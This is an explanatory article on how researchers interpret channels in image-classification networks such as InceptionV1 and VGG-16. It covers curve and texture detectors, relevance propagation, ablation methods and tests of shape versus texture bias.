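Even for channels unrelated to texture, a name based on what activates a channel most can be too specific about how later layers use it. For example, InceptionV1 has triangle detectors in mixed3a, built from line detectors in the previous layer. Later channels often seem to use them just to detect several edges at once, or combine them with many other channels to detect convex boundaries.

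Later channels use the arrangement of fur texture. Some mixed3a channels are "fur precursors", which respond to fur running in a particular direction. Channels in mixed3b combine them so that the directions converge, forming a detector for fur that parts, like the hair on a person's head. If you shuffled the positions of the precursors' activations, the local average would stay the same but the parting would disappear. The detector therefore depends on the unsmoothed layout of its inputs.

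Fur also helps the network recognise dogs. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues trace a circuit (a set of features and the weights between them) that detects dog heads. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, although they point out that the network could have detected "a jumble" of eyes, fur and snouts in any position. The two pathways inhibit each other over several layers, then feed channels that respond to heads facing either way. Channels for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side.

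A car channel in a later layer, mixed4c, has a similarly clear layout, with positive weights for windows at the top of its kernel and for wheels at the bottom. A uniform kernel would respond just as well to a car lying on its roof. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that more direct pathways also connect parts of heads to the later head detectors, so their circuit doesn't rule out that some channels respond to parts regardless of how they are arranged.

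Shape detectors may also help the network detect texture. Curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles from the curve. Researchers haven't settled whether this lets the network use them to detect fur in some contexts or is a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector.

### Seven arguments for curve detectors

Curve detectors are probably the most thoroughly studied channels in InceptionV1. The main family is in mixed3b and responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that these channels detect curves, and recommend using the same arguments to test other features. The table groups the arguments by what each one supports.

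| Argument | Result for curve detectors | Evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Optimised images contain curves | Response |
| Dataset examples | Photographs that activate a channel strongly contain curves at its preferred orientation | Response |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves activate the channel near that orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly | Response |
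| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one channel's response fades and the next one's rises | Response |
| Implementation | The incoming weights form a recognisable method for detecting curves | How the response arises |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights that researchers set by hand reproduce much of the response | How the response arises |
| Feature use | Detectors of circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the channels in the expected way | Use |

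Olah and colleagues describe three of the arguments as based on circuits, but only one of them concerns how later layers use a curve detector. The other two explain where its response comes from. All six arguments about response could hold for a channel that later layers barely use.

Mixed3b contains full curve detectors, and the layer before it contains simpler, early ones. The kernel connecting an early detector to a full detector of the same orientation is a 5 × 5 grid in which the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. At each point along its curve, the full detector needs a small piece of curve running in the right direction. The weights from early detectors of the opposite orientation are negative along the same path. The full detector's response therefore depends on how the pieces are arranged, and a patch with the right amount of curvature in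 the wrong places would activate it much less.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation by building curve detectors with hand-set weights and comparing them with InceptionV1's own channels on drawn curves. The handmade detectors responded much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations, but were less robust to changes in colour and texture. This is unusually strong evidence about how the response arises, because a vague or mistaken explanation would be unlikely to produce working detectors. The difference in robustness suggests that some of the original weights left out of the handmade version help keep texture from interfering.

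Researchers have applied some of the same methods to other kinds of network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) builds tuning curves for curve detectors from drawn curves with varying angles. For each angle, it records a feature's highest activation over all positions and images. These tuning curves are also evidence of how a feature responds, not of how the next layer uses it.

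### When the largest weights mislead

Researchers usually can't examine every weight in a network, so they tend to start with the largest. But a weight only has an effect when the earlier channel is active. If a channel is active at 1% of positions with a strength of 1, a weight of 2 from it adds an average of 0.02 to the later channel's input. A weight of 0.2 from a channel that is equally strong when active, but active at half of all positions, adds 0.1, five times as much.

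Channel 379 in mixed3b, a curve detector, is active in only about 11% of cases, and most of its activations are weak. Later layers receive these weak activations too, but a list of the channel's best images would leave them out. A researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly they activated the channel. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for about 55% of its total activation. Some of the rest came from subtle curves that the researcher had missed, and the strongest activations reliably came from curves.

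It also matters whether two features are ever active in the same input. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes how superposition, which packs many features into a few dimensions, creates "interference weights". These connect features without helping the network and may harm its performance. In one of their models, interference weights and useful weights overlapped in size, so removing small weights wouldn't have separated the two kinds. They propose measures that take less computation than testing every weight, such as a weight's average effect or how often it has any effect. They present the note as preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

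*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports the same problem in a trained network that predicts text. The largest direct weight from the text fragment "IN" favours "utions" as the next fragment, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Across the network, useful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output increased the prediction error by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by 0.1 nats.

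Large weights weren't always misleading there, since for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were also among the most useful. Both works concern text or artificial data, so it's a guess that InceptionV1 has the same problem to the same degree. But its bottlenecks do compress many channels into a few, which is what creates interference weights.

A large weight from a fur texture channel to a boundary detector isn't enough to show that the detector uses the channel. The two also have to be active together on real photographs, or the channel has to keep the detector from responding when it otherwise would.

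Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) write in *Visualizing Weights* that they don't know how much of the explanation is in the many small weights, but suspect that these weights matter for channels that respond to several unrelated things. Looking at a single object category can't settle a channel's role either. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, the overlap between the circuits for different categories ranged from less than 1% to more than 99%, so a connection that matters for one category may be irrelevant to another.

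### When a path crosses a ReLU

To estimate how one channel affects another two or more layers later, researchers often ignore the ReLUs and multiply the weights along the path. Voss and colleagues call the results expanded weights. Many published diagrams of InceptionV1 circuits use this shortcut even for neighbouring layers, ignoring the ReLU in the bottleneck between them.

The simplified boundary detector shows how expanded weights can mislead. It adds two opposite high-low frequency detectors. With fur on the left, their inputs are 8 and −8, and the ReLUs turn these into 8 and 0, for a total of 8. Without the ReLUs, the total would be 0. One detector applies the Sobel kernel to the fine-texture channel, and the other applies the same kernel with reversed signs, so the expanded weights cancel to zero at every position. Judging by these weights, the boundary detector would seem not to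 use texture.

Voss and colleagues found that channel 89 in InceptionV1's conv2d2 layer strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors that feed channel 345, which detects vertical boundaries. But the expanded weights from channel 89 to channel 345 are almost zero, because the positive and negative effects cancel. Anyone who relied on those weights would miss one of the clearest uses of a texture channel in the network.

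To get around this, Voss and colleagues suggest finding the largest effect that one channel can have on another, or measuring the effect on a particular image with all the ReLUs in place. They also suggest collecting such measurements from many images and looking for the main cases. In this example, that would probably separate fur on the left from fur on the right.

Schubert and colleagues also use a linear approximation for connections that skip a layer. They say it doesn't match the network's behaviour very well, but gives a reasonable idea of what would have happened if the channels in between had been active. Their evidence that boundary detectors use high-low frequency detectors doesn't depend on skipping a whole layer, so the cancellation doesn't undermine it.

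### Who decides what a channel is?

The claim that eight of the 20 channels help detect boundaries depends on someone having labelled those channels as boundary detectors. The researchers who sorted InceptionV1's early channels into families called the families ad hoc; they suspected that some were real and considered others a convenience. They also spent months studying the curve detectors but a few minutes on some other channels.

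Deciding what a channel detects takes a lot of judgement. Channel 406 in mixed4a, for example, looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with some puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. It makes more sense as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, although calling it a curve detector wasn't exactly false.

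In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers. One example is channel 376 in mixed3b, one of the four object boundary detectors that Schubert and colleagues use as illustrations. It responds to boundaries, but more strongly when one side has fur. The autoencoder appears to split it into two features with the same orientation, a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. If so, the channel is evidence that the network uses texture to find boundaries and also keeps some information about which texture was there.

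Gorton also found curve features at orientations to which no single channel had responded, which filled gaps in the original family. So even the best-studied family of channels missed some of the features the layer represents. Gorton calls the work a very early report, based on examples that seemed representative. The main experiments also covered only one branch of mixed3b, and later experiments showed that many features are spread over several branches.

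*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats the layer's response to curves as one continuous path rather than a set of separate curve detectors. The path returns to its starting point as a curve turns through 360 degrees. A plain circle would contain only one wave per turn, but the measured path also had components that repeat two and three times per turn. These were about a hundred times larger than in a control that used random noise. On this view, the individual channels are samples from a continuous response, and their number partly reflects how the network happened to divide it up.

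Channel 345 receives positive input from high-low frequency detectors of both polarities, whatever name we give it. Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. For channel 345, setting all the weights from detectors of one polarity to zero should weaken its response to a boundary with fine texture on the left, say, but leave its response to one with fine texture on the right about as strong as before. The two sides of the test images would need the same average brightness and colour, since the channel also receives input from edge and colour detectors.

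## How is a filter's contribution to the output measured?

Suppose the last layer of a network is a linear readout, which calculates the score for "dog" by multiplying each channel's activation by a weight and adding up the products. A fur channel with an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.01 contributes 0.1 to the score, while an ear channel with an activation of 1 and a weight of 2 contributes 2. The ear channel contributes twenty times as much even though the fur channel is ten times as active.

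Most channels aren't connected directly to the output. Their activations pass through further layers with ReLUs, so there is no single weight to multiply them by. Researchers mainly use ablation, gradient times activation, and relevance propagation instead.

### Three measures of contribution

Ablation means removing a channel and measuring what changes. In the simplest version, a researcher sets the channel's whole activation map to zero, runs the rest of the network as usual and compares the scores:

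$$\Delta_k=f(A)-f(A\ \text{with}\ A_k=0).$$

Here $f$ is the score and $A$ is the set of all activation maps in the layer. A positive $\Delta_k$ means channel $k$ raised the score. The method relies on zero being a fair stand-in for the channel's absence, and it requires an extra run of the network for every channel.

Gradient times activation estimates the same change for all channels at once:

$$G_k=\sum_p A_k(p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_k(p)}.$$

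Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how much the score would change if the activation fell to zero, assuming that the gradient stays constant.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and divides it among the units of the layer before, then divides each share again until it reaches the pixels. If $a_i$ is the activation of an earlier unit and $w_{ij}$ its weight to a later unit, it adds $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ to the later unit's total, $z_j$. The later unit's relevance $R_j$ is divided in the same proportions:

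$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

This assumes that proportional shares are a fair way to give credit.

In the linear readout, all three measures give 0.1 for the fur channel and 2 for the ear channel. With a ReLU, their values differ. The table shows a later channel that computes $\max(0,a-b)$ from two earlier channels, $a$ and $b$, for two pairs of activations.

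| $a$ | $b$ | Output | Ablation, $a$ | Ablation, $b$ | Gradient or relevance, $a$ | Gradient or relevance, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, removing $a$ lowers the output by only 2, because the ReLU stops it at zero. The gradient doesn't account for that limit and gives 3. In the second row, the ReLU is off, so the gradient and the relevance are zero for both channels. But $b$ turns the ReLU off, and removing $b$ would raise the output to 10.

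Relevance equals gradient times activation here. With the basic rule, this holds throughout a ReLU network as long as $z_j$ includes the bias. For an active unit, $z_j$ equals the activation, so the two cancel and each input receives its activation times its gradient as relevance. In practice, researchers use modified rules in different layers to get more stable heatmaps, so relevance can differ from gradient times activation.

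### Following one channel's relevance

An LRP heatmap shows which pixels supported a class, but it adds together the relevance that passed through every channel. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separated it by channel. Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), works as follows:

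1. Run the network on a photograph and store all the activations.
2. Choose a class, such as "dog". Use its score as the starting relevance, and give every other class a relevance of zero.
3. Pass the relevance back through the layers with the rule above.
4. At the layer of interest, keep the relevance of one channel and set that of the others to zero.
5. Continue to the pixels.

The fourth step adds one factor to the rule:

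$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_{jc}\,R_j,$$

where $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to the chosen channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. The resulting heatmap shows where the channel's support for "dog" came from, and its sum is the channel's contribution to the score for that photograph. A researcher can also keep several channels in a layer, or choose channels in several layers to follow one path through the network.

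Separating the channels can reveal a contribution from texture that an ordinary heatmap hides. In one photograph of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues found that fur contributed more to the score than the eye did. The eye was brighter in the combined heatmap because its relevance was concentrated on a few pixels, while the fur's was spread over many. A pixel heatmap can therefore make texture look less prominent than it is, whereas smoothing an activation map makes it look more prominent.

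To check whether people could use these explanations, Achtibat and colleagues trained two networks, one of which had learned to use a black border around the image. Participants had to judge from the explanations whether the border affected a prediction. With CRP, they recognised 89.1% of the cases in which it did and 72.6% of those in which it didn't. With Grad-CAM, the next best method, they recognised 74.9% and 52.6%. This test had a known right answer, which is rare in this field, but a border is much easier to point to than a texture.

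### Most active or most relevant

Researchers often interpret a channel by looking at the photographs that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues also ranked photographs by the channel's relevance to the prediction, and the two rankings could be quite different.

Channel 350 in a late layer of VGG-16, for example, responds to cars and coarse patterns. The photographs that activated it most showed brightly coloured cars and vegetables. Of the ten classes with the highest average activation, eight were vehicles, and the others were bananas and artichokes. But the channel was most relevant for the classes of alligators, limousines and crocodiles. Its relevance was highest in a photograph of an alligator, where it ranked second in its layer and accounted for 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. The photograph that activated it most showed an ambulance, and there it ranked only 27th and accounted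 for 0.8%.

Channel 361 in another version of VGG-16 appeared to detect thin white lines, since its most activating photographs included spider webs and whiskers. The photographs in which it was most relevant to the output mostly contained writing, and many were watermarked images from classes such as "safe", "whistle" and "mop". When Achtibat and colleagues gradually set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark on one photograph of a safe to zero, the network's confidence changed, but they concluded that the watermark wasn't decisive. Channel 361 also helped the network recognise pumas by their whiskers, so its role is broader than detecting watermarks, and removing it to stop the network using them could harm the recognition of pumas.

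Even in the first layer, a filter's strong responses can be misleading about where it is most relevant. In a network trained to recognise birds, two colour filters both responded strongly to green, but one was most relevant on yellow feathers because it also responded to yellow and the other didn't.

Achtibat and colleagues explain such differences with a simple case, in which a later unit has a positive weight from one channel and a negative weight from another, followed by a ReLU. Some inputs activate both channels strongly but leave the unit's output at zero, as in the second row of the table above. Other inputs activate the channels more weakly but produce a positive output, as in the first row. Ranking by activation picks the inputs that activate both channels strongly, although neither channel then passes anything on through that unit.

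They describe such inputs as having no value to the following layers. That is true of the channel with the positive weight, but the channel with the negative weight is keeping the unit off. Inhibition could be its main role, as with the texture-change detectors that inhibit InceptionV1's double boundary detector. Ablating the channel would reveal this role, which a ranking by relevance would miss.

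### How closely do activation and relevance agree?

Achtibat and colleagues report a correlation of 0.547 between activation and relevance across different inputs, but only for one strongly activating neuron in a middle layer of a ResNet. A "neuron" here is a single position in a channel's activation map. When they averaged activation and relevance over all the positions in a channel, the correlation was 0.111. Neither figure is an average over the network.

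Some correlation is expected, because activation is one of the factors in relevance. If the gradient were positive and the same for every input, the correlation under the basic rule would be exactly 1. With a correlation of 0.547, a linear fit to activation explains about 30% of the variation in relevance, so activation is a poor substitute for relevance even for that neuron.

The ranking also depends on how a researcher turns an activation map into one number. Adding up the activations favours widespread textures, while taking the maximum favours small details. For a channel that detects water texture, the sum selected underwater scenes, but the maximum mostly selected dogs' legs with long fur. For a bow-tie channel, the maximum selected ties, but the sum selected round shapes and orange objects. To choose the right method, a researcher would have to know how widespread the feature is, which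 may be what they want to find out.

Ranking by relevance gave similar photographs with either method. Across VGG-16's layers, the overlap between the most activating and the most relevant photographs was below 0.3 on average, even when both rankings used the sum. The relevant photographs are better evidence of use, but selectivity still has to be tested, because a channel that is relevant to sharks and coral might respond to blue, to ripples or to both.

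### Do selective channels matter more?

Relevance describes one prediction at a time. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to ask a broader question: are channels that respond mainly to one class more important to the network? They measured class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

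where $\mu_{\max}$ is the channel's average activation for its preferred class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all other classes. The value is 1 if the channel responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. For convolutional networks, they first averaged each activation map over its positions.

They then set single channels to zero and recorded how much the network's loss, a measure of its error, increased on test images. They did this with a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

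In the digit network, selectivity and the effect of ablation were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so less selective channels tended to matter more. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers had none. In the ImageNet network, selective channels were no more important than other channels.

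These results concern selectivity for classes. Morcos and colleagues say they did not examine selectivity for features like texture, and the two can differ widely. CIFAR-10 has four classes of furry mammals (cats, dogs, deer and horses). A perfect fur detector that responded equally to all four and to nothing else would have a class selectivity of only 0.5. It might be very important to the network without standing out on this measure.

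An average over all classes can also hide damage to a few of them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured each class separately and found that removing certain single channels harmed particular classes. Removing a single channel generally reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random mixture of channels did. It also reduced accuracy over all classes more, but the difference was small.

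*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes similar findings from other work. Removing a channel that is selective for one class can harm a different class, and gains in some classes can offset losses in others. The paper also distinguishes between using a selective channel and needing one. Ablation can show that a trained network depends on a channel, but another network might do the task equally well without learning such a channel.

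### Removing the channels for one class

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran a larger test of this kind on a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 types of scene. For each class, they removed the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer one at a time, without retraining, and ranked them by how much the network's accuracy fell on training images. They measured the final effect on other images, to avoid choosing channels that mattered only by chance.

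For ski resorts, the four most important channels matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the results of removing different sets of channels. In the "ski resort" test, the network only has to tell ski resorts from other scenes, and the chance level is 50%.

| Channels removed | Ski resort | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
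| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results for other classes were similar. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

Accuracy over all classes barely changes because ski resorts are only one class in 365. If the test images were divided equally among the classes, misclassifying every ski resort image would lower accuracy by at most 0.27 points. The measured drop was 0.7 points, so the 20 channels must also have helped with other classes. This is compatible with the results of Morcos and colleagues, who measured the effect on all classes together.

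The ablation is strong evidence that these channels contribute to recognising ski resorts, but it doesn't show what they respond to. The evidence for that is their labels, which Bau and colleagues assigned much as in Network Dissection. A channel labelled "snow" may respond to the smooth white surface or to the outline of a slope, and removing it would lower the score either way.

### Information that the output may not use

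A layer can contain information about shape or texture that doesn't affect the output. Islam and colleagues froze trained networks and trained a small convolutional module to draw an object's silhouette from the activations. If the module succeeds, the activations contain information about the silhouette. But the module has new weights, so its success isn't evidence that the original output uses that information. In one example, a network trained on stylised images correctly recognised a bird, although the module could recover only part of the bird's outline.

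The counts of shape and texture dimensions have the same limitation, because they come from correlations between activations on pairs of images. To connect these correlations with the output, a researcher could separately remove the channels with the highest correlations for texture and those with the highest correlations for shape. Removing a random group of the same size would show how much damage to expect from the number of channels alone. All three groups would need similar average activations, or the comparison might only show that removing channels with higher activations does more damage.

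### The subnetwork behind one feature

Contribution can also mean a channel's effect on a later feature instead of on the output. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, looked for the smallest part of a network that could reproduce the activations of one chosen channel. They removed single kernels, each of which connects one channel to one channel in the next layer. Their preferred score for a kernel was

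$$S=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|,$$

where $a$ is the map that the kernel produces before its filter adds the maps together, $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of that map, and $f$ measures the response of the chosen channel. This is gradient times activation, with an absolute value that stops positive and negative effects from cancelling. That matters for cases like InceptionV1's vertical boundary detector, where multiplying the weights along the paths made a texture channel seem almost irrelevant.

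Hamblin and colleagues added up each kernel's scores over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, kept the kernels with the highest totals and set the rest to zero without retraining. They then measured the correlation between the chosen channel's original activations and those in the pruned network. In several networks, choosing kernels by gradient-based scores preserved the activations better than choosing those with the largest weights.

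In the most extreme example, 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to a channel in AlexNet's third convolutional layer were enough to produce activations closely correlated with the original ones. The channel's feature visualisation looked complicated, but the 13-kernel circuit seemed to respond mainly to a magenta dot to the right of the centre. Other channels were much harder to reduce, and some quickly lost their original pattern of responses as the researchers removed kernels.

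The method can also separate the causes of a single channel's different responses. One channel in the fifth layer of a specially trained AlexNet responded to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues pruned the network once to preserve the response to the dogs and once to preserve the response to the cylinders. The two resulting circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged after that, and each preserved the response it was pruned for better than the other circuit did. When the researchers instead divided the same images into two random groups, the circuits were nearly the same. The channel therefore seems to combine two separate features rather than detect something that terriers and cylinders have in common.

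Even a channel that seems to detect one thing may have several parts. Hamblin and colleagues tested a concentric-circle detector with quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and orientations. A circuit pruned for one arc still responded to arcs of other sizes, but not to arcs at other orientations. Circuits for two different orientations shared less than 10% of their kernels.

A small circuit that reproduces a channel's activations is sufficient, but it may not be the only one. If two paths carry the same information, pruning can keep one and discard the other, although the original network uses both. Correlation is also insensitive to scale, so a circuit that halves every activation would still score 1. For the terrier and cylinder circuits, Hamblin and colleagues measured the difference in activation, which avoids this problem.

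### When removing a channel changes nothing

Suppose the output is the maximum of two channels, and both have an activation of 5. Removing either one leaves the output at 5, but removing both lowers it to 0. Someone who tested the channels one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

Gradients can fail in the same way. Suppose the output is

$$y=1-\max(0,\,1-a-b),$$

with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 1. The ReLU is off, so both gradients are zero. Removing one channel leaves $y$ at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Only joint ablation reveals that the output depends on them.

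*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports the effects of removing units from a small network that classifies digits. Removing either unit 12 or unit 19 from the first hidden layer left most of the sixes correctly classified, but removing both made the network misclassify a large part of them. Units can also interact in other ways. Removing units 5 and 10 separately improved the recognition of fives, and removing them together improved it by more than the sum of the separate gains.

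Training can encourage such backups. Dropout, a common training method, switches off units at random, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could become robust to this if training copies the same information into several units. They expect only as many copies as are needed to withstand the share of units that dropout removes.

Testing every combination of channels is rarely possible, because a layer with 512 channels has 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million groups of three. One shortcut is to remove channels as a group if they tend to be active together, but channels with similar activations can affect the output differently. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels in a VGG-16 that all responded to buttons. Two of them, which responded most strongly to round buttons, counted toward "remote control" and against "laptop", while a third, which responded most strongly to keyboard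 layouts, did the opposite. Removing all four at once could hide both effects.

Joint ablation also becomes harder to interpret as the group grows, because removing enough channels will damage any network. A drop in accuracy is informative only if removing the same number of other channels does less harm. If the network is retrained after the removal, the remaining channels can learn to take over. A network that recovers this way doesn't need the removed channels, but it may have been using them before.

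### Zero, the mean or another image?

Removing a channel can also do more damage than the loss of its information would. Suppose a channel's activation $a$ is always between 2.5 and 3.5 on real photographs, and a later channel computes $\max(0,2-a)$ from it. The later channel is then always off. If a researcher sets $a$ to zero, the later channel has an activation of 2, which it never had in training. Any harm this causes comes from that false signal rather than from lost information.

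Setting the channel to its mean, 3, avoids the problem here. But Morcos and colleagues found that using the mean did significantly more damage than zero in the CIFAR-10 network, so they used zero in their other experiments. They calculated a separate mean for each position in the activation map and removed increasing numbers of channels.

A likely explanation is that zero is a normal value after a ReLU. If a channel is 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never has. Setting the channel to 1 adds a weak signal for its feature on every image, and doing this to many channels at once could produce a very unusual combination of activations.

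A third option, resampling, is to replace the channel's activations with those from another, randomly chosen image, so that each value is one the channel really produces. If a later channel computes $\max(0,a-5)$ from the channel in the last example, its average output is 0.5. Resampling preserves that average, whereas replacing $a$ with its mean would always give 0. The result varies from one replacement to the next, so a researcher has to average over many.

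Resampling can still create combinations of activations that never occurred in training. A fur channel's map from a photograph of a cat may not fit the ear and leg maps from a photograph of a dog. Taking the maps for a group of related channels from the same image reduces this mismatch, but then the experiment measures the contribution of the whole group.

Choosing the right replacement image can also make the test more specific. If the new activations come from an image of the same dog repainted with another texture, the change in the score mainly reflects how the channel responds to texture. If they come from a photograph of a car, the change may also reflect the loss of the dog's shape and position. The two tests can therefore give different results for the same channel, even though both count as ablation.

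### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Recent work on sparse autoencoder features covers both what in the image causes a feature to activate and how the output changes when the feature is active. These are different causal questions, so answering the first doesn't answer the second.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) used relevance propagation and similar methods to trace each feature's activation in CLIP's vision transformer back to the image. This network divides an image into patches and lets each patch take in information from the others. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active at a patch of background floor, but its activation depended on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture.

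To test their explanations, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original one by one. The feature's activation recovered faster when they inserted the patches with the highest attribution scores first than when they started with those where the feature was most active. In the first 100 features of each layer, they looked for features whose most active patches didn't match the patches that caused the activation. Such features were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. This figure is rough because they sorted the features by eye, a judgement they call subjective.

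These tests change the image and measure the feature, so they explain the feature's response more reliably than an activation map does. They don't measure whether "Despair" affects anything CLIP does later.

To measure a feature's contribution to the output, a researcher has to change the feature. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes suppressing features in vision transformers and compares this to the knockout experiments in which geneticists disable a gene. If a feature seems to stand for blue plumage, for example, a researcher can suppress it and check whether the network still identifies the bird as the same species.

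Suppressing a feature can be more precise than ablating a channel. In the earlier two-channel example, fur produced the activations (1, 0), a curve produced (0, 1) and the front of a car produced (1, 1). Setting the first channel to zero on a photograph of a car leaves (0, 1), which later layers would treat as a curve. Subtracting the car feature leaves (0, 0), which avoids the false curve. But the autoencoder can misclassify a patch of fur with a curve in it as a car, and suppressing the "car" feature then removes both the fur and the curve.

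## Does a network full of texture-responsive filters classify by texture?

A network can have hundreds of channels that respond to fur, bark and brick and still classify most objects by their contours. Researchers test which cues a whole network uses by changing its input images and recording how it classifies them. One kind of test combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. A second kind weakens a single cue in ordinary photographs and measures how far accuracy falls. The two kinds of test have led to opposite conclusions about the same networks.

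### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known test comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. It makes its images by style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of an image to reduce an error with two parts:

$$\alpha\sum_{i,k}\big(F_{ik}-F^{\text{object}}_{ik}\big)^2+\beta\sum_{i,j}\big(G_{ij}-G^{\text{texture}}_{ij}\big)^2.$$

$F$ contains the new image's activations in a trained network, $G$ is the Gram matrix of $F$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two parts. In practice, the two parts use different layers. The first part compares activations position by position, which preserves the object's layout. The second ignores positions, so it brings in the texture without its original arrangement. The procedure can combine a photograph of a cat with a close-up of an elephant's hide to make a cat with wrinkled grey skin.

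The experimenters combined 160 objects on white backgrounds with 48 textures from the same 16 categories. All four networks in the study had classified every source image correctly. They left out 80 of the 1,280 combined images, in which the shape and texture came from the same category. People saw each image for a fraction of a second, then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't favour shape or texture.

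The measure is called shape bias. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, it is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for AlexNet. A typical network classified the cat in elephant skin as an elephant.

The formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested their own ResNet-50 on the same images in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 40% of its answers fell into this group. Its answers matched the shape 11.7% of the time and the texture 48.4% of the time, for a shape bias of 19.5%.

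"Texture" also has a broad meaning in this test. The texture images for animals show skin or fur, but bottles have no characteristic surface, so the experimenters used pictures of many bottles side by side. A channel that detects the outline of one bottle would respond all over such a picture, and could help produce an answer that counts as texture-based.

### Training on repainted photographs

To test whether the preference comes from the training data, the experimenters repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserved the object's shape but made its texture useless for identifying it. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. Since the architecture was the same, convolution alone doesn't make a network prefer texture.

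The experimenters used one style-transfer method for the training images and another for the test images, so the result doesn't depend on a single method. Both methods replace surface textures, though, so part of the increase may come from training the network to ignore replaced textures.

The new network also did fairly well on ordinary photographs, with the correct class among its top five guesses 82.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. But the experimenters had started from a network already trained on ImageNet, so some of this ability may come from that training. The ordinary network's top five guesses included the correct class for only 16.4% of repainted photographs, so ordinary training doesn't teach a network to classify using only the cues that survive repainting.

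### How much can a network do with small patches?

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, took the opposite approach and built networks that cannot use an object's overall shape. In their BagNets, the last convolutional layer has a receptive field of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The score for class $c$ is an average over all $P$ patches in the image:

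$$\ell_c=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathbf w_c\cdot\mathbf f(x_p).$$

Here $\mathbf f(x_p)$ is a list of 2,048 features of patch $p$, and $\mathbf w_c$ contains the weights for the class. The average does not depend on where the patches are. A BagNet gives an image of five separate wheels a higher bicycle score than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

The correct class was among the network's top five guesses 87.6% of the time with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, the latter about the same as for AlexNet. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without seeing whole outlines. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* reports that the 9-pixel version reached only 10.0% when trained and tested on repainted photographs, compared with 70.0% on ordinary ones. So repainting removes most of the information in very small patches.

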